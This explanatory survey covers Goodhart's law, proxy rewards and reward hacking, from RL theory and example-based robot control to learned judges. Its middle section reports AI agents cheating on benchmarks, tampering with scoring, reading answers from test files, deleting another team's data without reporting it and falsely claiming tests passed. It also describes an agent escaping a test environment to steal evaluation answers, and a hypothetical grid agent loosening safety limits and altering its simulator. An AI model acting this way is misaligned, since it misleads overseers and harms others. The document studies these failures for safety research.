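Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when optimising a proxy starts to lower the true reward. They used simulated worlds small enough to analyse exactly, including grids for a robot to cross, worlds with a cliff it could fall from, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew a true reward function and an unrelated one at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from nearly accurate to nearly useless. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, and in 19.3 percent of the experiments the true reward peaked and then fell.

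That percentage depends on how the worlds and proxies were generated, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. It does show that a decline is common but not inevitable, even though many of the proxies were poor.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

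Imagine a walker in a fenced field. The true goal is to get as far east as possible, but the walker's instructions, the proxy, are to get as far north-east as possible. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, so at first every step north-east also takes the walker east. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees west of north. Each metre walked north along the fence takes the walker about 0.42 metres further north-east, which improves the proxy, but also 0.34 metres west, which sets back the true goal.

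The faces of the solid are the limits of what any policy can do, so they act like the fence. An optimiser that reaches a face has to turn, and each turn may take it away from the true goal. Each turn also slows progress on the proxy, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a warning sign.

Their stopping rule requires the designer to set an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. The system stops when its progress on the proxy, per unit of distance, falls below the fastest possible rate multiplied by the sine of that limit. With a limit of 45 degrees, the threshold is about 0.71 of the fastest rate, so the walker should stop at the fence, where progress drops to 0.42. If the designer knew that the true goal lay within 20 degrees of north-east, the threshold would be 0.34 and the walker could safely continue, because following that stretch of fence still makes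 progress in every direction within that range.

The rule prevented a decline in all of their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of the world. It stops optimisation as soon as continuing would do worse on any possible true goal within the angle, even if it would do better on most. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. If the designer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

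### Cheating by today's agents

Reward hacking by current AI agents is a direct sign that a proxy no longer matches the goal. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

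The company tested 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
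| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates also vary widely with the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and audited every attempt. The models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so the pass rate, which is the proxy, overstated their real success by more than half. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's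 infrastructure.

Severe cases seem to be rarer in everyday work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then announced that the tests were converted. Such counts can be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases.

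None of these studies varied the optimisation pressure on a single model, so they can't show at what point more pressure starts to do harm. They are evidence against the idea that a more capable model always cheats more, since the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have some of the lowest rates. This may be because developers improve the proxy between releases, for example by penalising the forms of cheating they have discovered. A low rate doesn't rule out serious incidents. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

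### How much information does a safe objective need?

Penalising each new form of cheating works only if designers notice it in time. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much an objective would have to contain to be safe from the start. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which score only outcomes. Other objectives judge the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a person would do.

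One definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. An untrained robot that moves at random will fall over, achieving nothing but doing little harm, so the world keeps roughly its present value. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to suit it, and almost everything people care about would probably disappear. The designer sets a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes, and any result below it counts as catastrophic.

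Marklund and colleagues prove that a system with full knowledge of its environment can stay above the threshold only if

information in the objective ≥ D / p

where the information is the number of bits the objective carries about the true goal. If the designers train a reward model on human choices, for example, the record of those choices must contain at least that many bits.

D reflects how hard it is to single out a safe outcome. It is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold. The second coin's is the average true value of what an optimiser with an arbitrary objective would produce, plus half the standard deviation of that value. When good outcomes are rarer, the second probability is closer to zero and D is larger.

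The other factor, 1/p, reflects how uncertain it is that the system can bring about any particular outcome. Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable system could produce it by trying, averaged over all the environments the system might be in. If p is one in a million, the objective needs a million times D.

### Why one safe outcome is not enough

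Dividing by p makes the bound large because the designer needs more than one safe outcome. If the outcome the objective ranks highest is impossible, the system will choose the second, so that one has to be safe too. If the second is also impossible, the third has to be safe, and so on. The objective therefore has to rank safe outcomes in roughly its top 1/p places.

The proof is easiest to follow in a simplified case with an attainability of 1 percent, where all outcomes are sorted at random into 100 groups. Once the system is running, only one group turns out to be possible, and the system picks the highest-scoring outcome in it. The designer doesn't know in advance which group it will be, so the objective has to give a safe outcome the highest score in nearly every group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify the safe ones in the others, so the designer has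 to supply this information 100 times over.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps its current service. Random changes to the code would probably cause only small problems, since an incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. But suppose a highly capable agent is rewarded for having few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and outages fall. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both scores are excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

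The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually correct any particular failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. An outcome here is the entire future record of requests, data, and logs. They estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, which is feasible. But any particular record is probably unattainable, so the contingency plan might have to describe millions or billions of them, and storing millions of terabytes is not feasible.

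The theorem doesn't supply these quantities, and the bound can be modest. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective would give 0.001 and attainability is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. D grows only with the logarithm of how rare good outcomes are, so it reaches terabytes only if they are astronomically rare. They may be that rare if we count every possible sequence of data, since nearly all are meaningless. But a designer would not need to rule out the meaningless sequences one by one.

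### Can the system generalise?

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is terrible would reveal nothing about how bad a blackout a minute later would be. Real preferences don't work this way, and both people and AI systems generalise from one case to similar ones.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version. They sort outcomes into groups and assume that all outcomes in a group have the same true value, while the values of different groups are independent. The system can then generalise perfectly within a group. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the system's chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable group.

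They argue that grouping similar outcomes barely helps. They reason that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and that in the extreme case either every outcome in a group is possible or none is. The group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, and the contingency plan is as long as before. The extreme case would be realistic if, for example, all the outcomes in a group depended on a spare transformer that the company might not own.

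In other cases the assumption fails badly. Suppose a storm will arrive at some point in the next million seconds, or about twelve days, and a group contains one safe outcome for each possible second. Each outcome is attainable only if the storm comes at that second, so its attainability is one in a million. But the storm must arrive at one of those seconds, so one of the outcomes is always possible, which makes the attainability of the group 1 and removes the million-fold factor.

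The size of the bound therefore depends on whether similar safe outcomes tend to become impossible together or substitute for one another. A grid probably has outcomes of both kinds. The theorem shows that an objective fixed in advance must rank an acceptable outcome first in nearly every situation the system may face, but not that this requires an impossible amount of information.

The theorem also covers only systems that fully optimise a fixed objective. Developers often stop training early and then leave the system unchanged. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective when people use it, although it might behave as if it were. They leave open the question of when it would be safe.

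### A little optimisation can still help

A poor objective can be useful if the system pursues it gently. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their setup, the system starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment or the true goal. It then adjusts the probabilities to improve its proxy score, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting distribution. A larger penalty means less optimisation pressure.

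Suppose there are two such policies, with true values of 0.6 and 0.4. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. If a weak clue makes the system choose the better one 55 percent of the time, the average rises to 0.51. However little information the designers can provide, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and, at some level of pressure, gives a better result than no optimisation. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

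The theorem doesn't show how to find the right pressure or how large the gain will be, and it doesn't guarantee that any given proxy will work. In the example, the gain is small because the clue is weak. Marklund and colleagues see the loss of potential benefits as the main drawback of restraint, and they suggest that letting the system keep learning what people want might avoid that loss.

### When maximising the proxy is the best choice

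Some apparent failures are sensible decisions under uncertainty. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that can move left or right and doesn't know which of two reward functions is correct. One gives a point for each turn spent in the left square, and the other for each turn in the right square. If the left one is even slightly more probable, say 51 percent, the robot should go left and stay there, because alternating would waste turns moving between the squares and earn less on average. Someone who favoured the right square, but didn't know which reward function the robot would find more probable, would agree in advance to a policy of picking the more probable one and sticking with it.

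The conclusion changes if returns diminish. Suppose the robot has 100 turns, the value of a square is the square root of the number of turns spent there, and travel takes no time. The best plan is then about 52 turns on the left and 48 on the right, with an expected value of about 7.1, compared with 5.1 for staying on the left. The post suggests that people fear maximised proxies partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both.

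The post lists further conditions under which we needn't unduly fear optimisation. The system should weigh all the candidate objectives by their probability instead of picking the most likely one, and should put them on a common scale so that an easily satisfied one doesn't dominate. The candidates must also include the true goal, with no penalty for its complexity. According to the post, this is the hardest condition to ensure. It is the condition that fails when a proxy leaves out something people care about.

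A related proposal is to tell the system that its proxy is imperfect. *All I know is Goodhart* considers a factory that should make nails but has pieces of straight metal as its proxy. If the system assigns equal probability to errors in either direction, they cancel out and it still maximises the proxy. But people who worry about Goodhart's law believe more specifically that maximising the proxy would be worse than some default policy. If the system rules out every candidate for the true goal that contradicts this belief, simply maximising metal is no longer its best plan.

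A commenter on the post replied that ruling out one harmful plan achieves little, because the system can look for another plan that produces huge amounts of metal, and nothing it has learned would count against that one. The reply is convincing unless the system also knows how the harm from one plan relates to the harm from another. The bound for safe objectives depends on this same question of generalisation.

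The strongest claims about proxies seem to lead to implausible conclusions when applied to people. Suppose a man who cares about his brother, but has only an imperfect idea of what his brother wants, becomes much more intelligent and powerful. Most people would expect him to do at least some good by his brother's own standards, even if his understanding of them remained imperfect. But if optimising any imperfect idea eventually destroys what it was meant to serve, his brother should dread the change.

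Someone who accepts the claims about proxies might answer that evolution shaped people to care for their relatives, and that no similar process has shaped AI. This explains where people's concern comes from, but not how an imperfect form of it survives in a world so unlike the one in which it evolved. They might also answer that people don't search hard enough to find the plans that would exploit their mistakes. That is probably true of ordinary people, and nobody has observed a vastly more powerful person, so the example of people caring for their relatives can't show that imperfect concern is safe however much pressure it is under.

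The example does show that a more intelligent agent need not search harder for the highest score. A thoughtful person who knew about the optimiser's curse would not score a trillion plans for a brother's life and carry out the one that scored highest.

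## Can examples of the finished state replace a score?

People often explain a task by showing the result they want. A photograph of a laid table shows how many forks there should be and where they go, without anyone having to decide how many points a fork is worth. Designers can do the same for a robot by collecting examples of the finished state, and the robot then has to work out how to reach it. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) calls this example-based control.

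Example-based control needs less from the teacher than imitation does. To teach a robot to hammer a nail by imitation, a person records whole demonstrations, including every position and movement of the arm, for the robot to reproduce. With example-based control, the person only has to provide pictures of a nail already in the board. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes this as showing what the outcome is instead of how to reach it. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task the robot's way. Someone with two hands can arrange the objects for a robot that has one arm, or find suitable pictures online. The robot can then find its own method, which may be better than a person's but may also do damage that the pictures don't show.

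### A classifier as the reward

The simplest version uses a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a picture shows success. The designers train it on pictures of success and failure. They then train the robot by reinforcement learning, using the logarithm of the classifier's estimate as the reward. An estimate of 0.01 gives a reward of about −4.6 and one of 0.9 gives about −0.1, so the reward rises as the robot's surroundings look more like the pictures of success.

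A set of pictures can describe a task that has several acceptable outcomes. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a robot to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, using pictures of the book in different slots. The robot usually chose the nearest slot. With a single goal image, it would have taken the book to the same slot every time.

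However, the classifier's estimate is still a proxy. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot whose task was to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, unlike any of the failures in the training set, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the task wasn't done. Training makes a classifier accurate on images like those in its training set but does little to control its output on other images, and reinforcement learning finds the ones where that output is high. Researchers call this classifier exploitation, and it is a case of extremal failure.

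A fixed classifier is easy to set up, but the robot can easily exploit it. A large enough collection of examples of failure would prevent this, but it would have to cover every situation the robot could reach. Compiling it could be as hard as writing a complete objective.

### Retraining the classifier as the robot learns

Fu and colleagues' method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), takes its failures from the robot's own behaviour:

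1. The robot acts, at first more or less at random, and records the states it reaches.
2. A training step adjusts the classifier to separate those states from the exemplars.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the robot reaches states the classifier takes for exemplars.
4. The cycle repeats until the classifier can't tell the robot's states from the exemplars.

If the robot finds an arm position that the classifier wrongly counts as success, that position appears among the failures in the next round and soon stops earning a high reward, without anyone having to supply pictures of failure.

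The method also labels the robot's real successes as failures, but the classifier can still rate them well above the peculiar arm position. Suppose it sees equal numbers of exemplars and robot states, and one finished state makes up 10 percent of the exemplars but only 1 percent of the robot's states. The best estimate of the probability that this state is an exemplar is then 10/11, or about 0.91. The best estimate for the arm position is 0, because it never occurs among the exemplars. Once the robot also reaches the finished state 10 percent of the time, the estimate for that state falls to 0.5, which is still far above 0.

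VICE separates the reward from this decline by giving the classifier a particular form:

D = p / (p + π)

Here D is the classifier's output, π is the probability that the current policy chooses the action the robot took, and p is a learned estimate of how likely the robot's state and action are to count as success. When the robot matches the exemplars, D settles at one half, but the reward depends on p, which doesn't have to fall.

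Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier in three simulated tasks. A point had to navigate a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot three metres away, and a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The fixed classifier was trained on examples of failure from a robot acting at random. A third version received a reward of 1 whenever it was actually in the goal region. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, so lower is better.

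| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant finished almost as far from its goal as it started. VICE did better than the true signal on two of the tasks. The true signal gives a robot no reward until it reaches the goal, while the classifier's estimate tends to rise as the robot gets closer.

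Pictures of success don't show whether the robot should reach that state once or stay in it, so designers have to decide this separately. The choice changes the behaviour. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to approach a target, requiring it to succeed either at least once or at every moment. Its average distance from the target was about the same in both cases, but its closest approach was 0.97 in the first and 2.01 in the second. In the second case, it lost reward for every step it spent away from the target.

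### Tests on a physical robot

VICE usually needed thousands of examples, which is a lot for a user to provide. Singh and colleagues reduced the number by letting the robot ask questions. At regular intervals, the system shows a person the picture that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and asks whether it is one. If the person says yes, the system adds the picture to its examples. Singh and colleagues chose the highest-rated pictures because the robot can exploit the classifier only when it gives a failure a high rating.

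They tested this on a robot arm whose only input was a small camera image. Each task had 80 pictures of successful outcomes. The table shows the percentage of ten final trials in which the robot succeeded.

| Task | Questions | Training time | VICE with questions | Questions alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
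| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier never worked. VICE alone failed completely on the mug, so retraining the classifier isn't enough when examples are scarce. The robot succeeded when a person also gave answers for fewer than 1 percent of its steps. But there were only ten trials, and a robot with a true success rate of 80 percent would still get ten out of ten in about one test in nine.

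The cloth task also shows the benefit of judging more of the outcome. Singh and colleagues tried a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper close to its final position. The gripper moved there in a straight line, and the cloth did not end up draped over the box. A reward learned from the camera images could depend on the cloth, because the images included it.

### What retraining leaves unsolved

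By 2021, classifier rewards had worked mainly on short tasks in which the robot could find the goal without much exploration. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) explains why. In step 2 of VICE, a powerful classifier can learn to give every state the robot has visited a probability close to 0, which leaves the robot with no indication of which way to go. Designers can smooth the classifier so that its estimate rises gradually near the exemplars, but this may mislead the robot. In a maze, a spot just across a wall from the goal looks close to it, so the robot goes there and stays.

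The proposed remedy, MURAL, makes the classifier less certain about unfamiliar states. For each state, it compares how well a classifier could fit the data if that state were labelled a success and if it were labelled a failure. In the simplest case, where every state is treated separately, a state the robot has visited n times without success gets an estimated probability of success of 1/(n + 2). An unvisited state gets 1/2 and one visited eight times gets 1/10. As the estimate for the spot by the wall falls, the robot explores elsewhere. MURAL solved all the navigation and manipulation tasks in its tests, including ones where earlier classifiers failed.

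This helps a stuck robot, but it also rewards the robot for entering unfamiliar states, where a classifier is least reliable. That is harmless in a simulated maze, but a robot in a kitchen would need something else to make it act carefully.

A more basic limit is that VICE can make the robot's results match the exemplars only as far as a particular classifier can tell from particular pictures. A photograph of a draped cloth doesn't show whether the box underneath is cracked. The protection also depends on continued retraining. If designers freeze the classifier and keep optimising against it, the classifier no longer learns to treat the robot's new tricks as failures.

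### Learning which actions lead to success

Both fixed classifiers and VICE evaluate states and use reinforcement learning to find actions that lead to successful ones. Eysenbach and colleagues combined these two steps in recursive classification of examples, which trains a classifier to estimate whether an action will lead to success later.

The designers have pictures of a nail in a board and a record of what the robot has tried, but no labels showing which movements helped. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) describes how the method fills in the missing labels. A success example counts as a success by definition. For any other step, the method uses its own prediction for the following step. If success is likely from there, the present action was probably a good one.

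The rule is a modified Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, a foundation of reinforcement learning, sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The modified version is

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) p(s) + γ × average of C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

Here C(s, a) is the classifier's output for taking action a in state s, and p(s) is the probability that state s already counts as success. The next state and action are s′ and a′, and the average is over their possible values. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives more weight to early success. The ratio C/(1 − C) is the discounted probability of success from now on.

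Suppose γ is 0.9 and a nail, once in the board, stays there. In that final state the ratio is 1, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. A hammer blow that will drive the nail in has a ratio of 0.9, because the task isn't done yet but will be at the next step. A blow after which one more is needed has a ratio of 0.81, and one that bends the nail beyond use has a ratio of 0. By choosing the action with the highest ratio, the robot finishes as soon as it can.

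Nobody knows p(s), so the training procedure uses the examples in its place. It pushes the classifier's output towards 1 on success examples. On each recorded step, it pushes the ratio towards γ times the ratio at the next step. If γ is 0.9 and the next ratio is 0.5, the target is 0.45. Repeating this carries information backwards from the finished state to the actions that led to it.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to maximising an ordinary reward, (1 − γ)p(s). The examples replace the formula a designer would otherwise write, but the robot still maximises a single number, the probability of success as the examples define it.

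### What the examples don't determine

The examples alone can't determine that probability, because how often each kind of success appears among them depends on how often the person tried it as well as on how well it works. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine a person who tidies things onto shelves at eye level and a robot that mostly handles shelves near the floor. Suppose 80 percent of the person's examples show the high shelf, but only 10 percent of the robot's experience involves it. The method divides the first frequency by the second, which gives 8 for the high shelf and 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for the low one. The robot would treat the high shelf as 36 times more satisfactory, even though the person may have used it more often only because they are taller.

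Earlier methods, including VICE, implicitly relied on the same assumption. One response is to prepare for the worst possible mismatch between the person's habits and the robot's. The robot then has to spread its visits over many of the examples instead of settling on the easiest, which amounts to matching a distribution of outcomes. If some of the examples later turn out to be mistakes, it still succeeds on the others.

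Eysenbach and colleagues tested recursive classification in simulation, giving it 200 success examples for each of seven tasks, including opening a drawer, lifting an object and hammering a nail. They measured progress with the tasks' usual rewards, which the robot never received, and did not report success rates. Recursive classification outperformed VICE and the other methods on every task, and was the only one to make any progress on hammering and on moving an object between bins. It opened a drawer about as well with one example as with 200, but needed 20 for pushing and 100 for reaching.

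In another test, the robot had to reach an object whose size changed in every trial, so it could never reproduce an example exactly. It succeeded anyway, which suggests it had learned something more general than a set of pictures. But the method failed on camera-image versions of the harder tasks.

The method needs little from the user and has fewer parts than VICE because it has no separate reward to learn. It isn't clear how well it resists exploitation. Like VICE, it trains on the robot's own states as negative examples, and the hidden rewards rose, so the robot wasn't merely fooling the classifier. But the tasks were short and left little scope for tricks. For one task, clearing an object off a table, the researchers made the success examples by deleting the object from the simulated scene, so the examples can't show whether the object should go into a cupboard or onto the floor.

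### Vision-language models as judges

More recent work often doesn't need a collection of pictures for each task. Instead, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, scores footage of the robot against a written instruction such as "open the drawer". The user only has to write the instruction, because the model has already learned what success looks like from training on other images and videos.

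These judges make plain mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robots, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and full marks to one that was holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot that trained on such scores in a simulated assembly task. The predicted reward climbed throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

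One partial remedy is to require a higher probability of success. The judge in *VLAW* (2026) accepted too many failures when it answered yes or no, so *VLAW* counted an attempt as successful only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives. But a higher threshold can also reject real successes, and it still accepts failures to which the judge gives a probability above the threshold.

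In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge specifically to recognise failure. They spoiled recordings of competent robots. In simulation they inserted random movements, and in real videos they reversed short sections so that the robot appeared to undo its work. The judge learned from 1.2 million examples of step-by-step reasoning about 41,000 videos. With this judge as their only source of reward, robots that started with random behaviour learned 24 of 40 new tasks. With GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or other existing judges, they learned fewer than ten.

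SOLE-R1 and VICE both train the judge on examples of failure. VICE collects these from the robot as it trains, while SOLE-R1 learns from a large stock of them in advance and then stays fixed. SOLE-R1's approach spares the user from collecting examples, but its developers need far more data, and a robot may still find a failure unlike any in the stock. Schroeder and colleagues found SOLE-R1 much harder to exploit than general-purpose models, though not immune.

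### Reference answers

Developers of language models can use a reference answer in the same way as a picture of success. A program compares the model's answer with one known to be right and rewards the model for being close. Schroeder and colleagues used this method to train SOLE-R1 itself. The model watches part of a video and estimates how far the task has progressed, on a scale from −100 to 100. It earns up to 1.5 points for accuracy and up to 0.5 for using the right format. The accuracy points shrink exponentially as the estimate moves away from the true figure.

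Explanations are harder to compare with a reference than single numbers are, because a bad explanation can share the reference's wording and a good one may not. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Some of the rewards checked a model's evidence for keywords, which could introduce new shortcuts. A keyword check is a narrow comparison, like rewarding the robot with the cloth only for its gripper's position. Tying the reward to the meaning of the evidence helped reduce reward hacking.

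### When success and failure rise together

Designers commonly trust a learned judge if it scores successes above failures and the robot succeeds more often after training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that a judge can pass both checks while the robot learns to do the wrong thing. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a reward model called Robometer as the judge. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. When they instead rewarded the robot using the simulator's own record of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

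Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but in most of the failures the robot had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54 percent of the time.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both outcomes become more common. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 10 percent of attempts, scoring 0.8, and the wrong drawer in another 10 percent, scoring 0.7. The other 80 percent achieve nothing and score 0.2. Training with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy multiplies the frequency of each outcome by an exponential function of its score, then rescales the frequencies to total 100 percent. If the multiplier is e^(2 × score), the right drawer rises to about 24 percent and the wrong one to 19 percent, while attempts that achieve nothing fall to 57 percent.

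With ten times the pressure, the figure for the wrong drawer falls back to about 12 percent, because the right drawer scores higher. More pressure helps only if the judge scores the right drawer above the wrong one. In a second experiment that started from a different policy, Robometer scored the wrong drawer higher about 63 percent of the time.

This explanation lets designers test a judge before training. They run the starting policy, sort its attempts by outcome and check whether any harmful outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues used the test on a task in which a robot had to stack a particular cube and ignore a decoy. They predicted that training would make the robot stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement but did not rise in the other two. The test requires someone to think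 of the harmful outcome and recognise it, and the starting policy must produce it at least occasionally.

The drawer problem carried over to a physical robot. After training on Robometer's scores in simulation, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.5 percent of 120 trials, up from 10.8 percent before training. It failed by opening the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent, up from 8.3 percent.

Luo and colleagues also found a repair that needs no labels. They redrew the frames of each simulated attempt, putting every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and had Robometer score the attempt again. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, because the redrawn frames showed it in its original position. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8 percent, and success was 18.3 percent. The repair has a drawback for any task where the surroundings matter.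 If the robot knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the redrawn frames would show the glass still standing.

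## What makes an outcome close to the exemplar?

A system that looks for the outcome nearest an exemplar needs a distance measure, and the measure gives every outcome a number for the system to make as small as possible. The designers may therefore have swapped one proxy for another. Set out in full, this objection has three premises:

1. Minimising a distance is the same as maximising its negative, so a distance is an objective like any other.
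2. No distance measure that designers can write down or train ranks all outcomes exactly as they would.
3. A strong search tends to find the outcomes on which the measure and the designers disagree.

A distance is an objective by definition, and nobody claims to have a perfect measure of closeness to the exemplar. If a strong search also finds outcomes that the measure misjudges, the outcome that the system rates as nearest may be a bad one. Whether the search will find them is less certain, because that depends on where they lie and whether the system can reach them.

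### What the exemplar gains

When OpenAI's system maximised points in CoastRunners, nobody knew beforehand what the highest-scoring outcome would look like. With a distance measure, the designers do know, because the exemplar has a distance of 0 and no outcome can score better. Searching harder for a small distance does no harm if the exemplar is good, the system can reach it, and the measure covers everything that matters.

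An exemplar also shows many features at once. A photograph of a laid table shows that there are forks and glasses on it and that there is no cat, a condition that someone scoring the table by its cutlery would probably forget to include.

Another advantage is that the system gets no reward for overshooting the exemplar. In the two-feature world, happiness (x) and beauty (y) share a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the true value is x + y. Suppose the designers compare only happiness with an exemplar, at x = 3.3, and the world starts at (3, 3). The system raises happiness by 0.3 and stops. The new state uses about 17.8 of the 20 units, so the system doesn't need to take any from beauty. A system that maximised happiness would continue to (4.25, 0).

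However, nothing protects beauty either. The states (3.3, 3.3) and (3.3, 0) are equally close to the exemplar, although their true values are 6.6 and 3.3. If the quickest way to raise happiness also destroyed beauty, the system would have no reason to choose another way.

### Searching for a small distance

A robot can't try every possible plan to see which one ends nearest the exemplar, so many robots use a world model, a program that predicts the result of a series of actions. The robot searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

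Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens when this search runs longer. Their standard planner tries 300 series of actions, keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distance, generates new ones like them and repeats this 30 times. In a task called Wall, the planner had to find a way through a door between two rooms. For each of 148 problems, the researchers carried out the best plan so far after every round. The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted distance kept falling between rounds 11 and 30. The final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

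This is the optimiser's curse, with the error coming from the world model's mistakes. Given one failing plan and one working plan, using the predicted distance to identify the failing one was right about 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

These results support the claim that strong search finds errors, in this case errors in the predictions. Tian and colleagues found that the distance between the goal picture and the place where the plan actually ended rose after round 11. Applying the measure to the actual outcomes would have ruled out the bad plans. On Wall, the problem was partly in the training data, where the recorded positions did not match the pictures.

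The damage also varied widely across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved at some point in the search, and the other six lost at most 8 percent.

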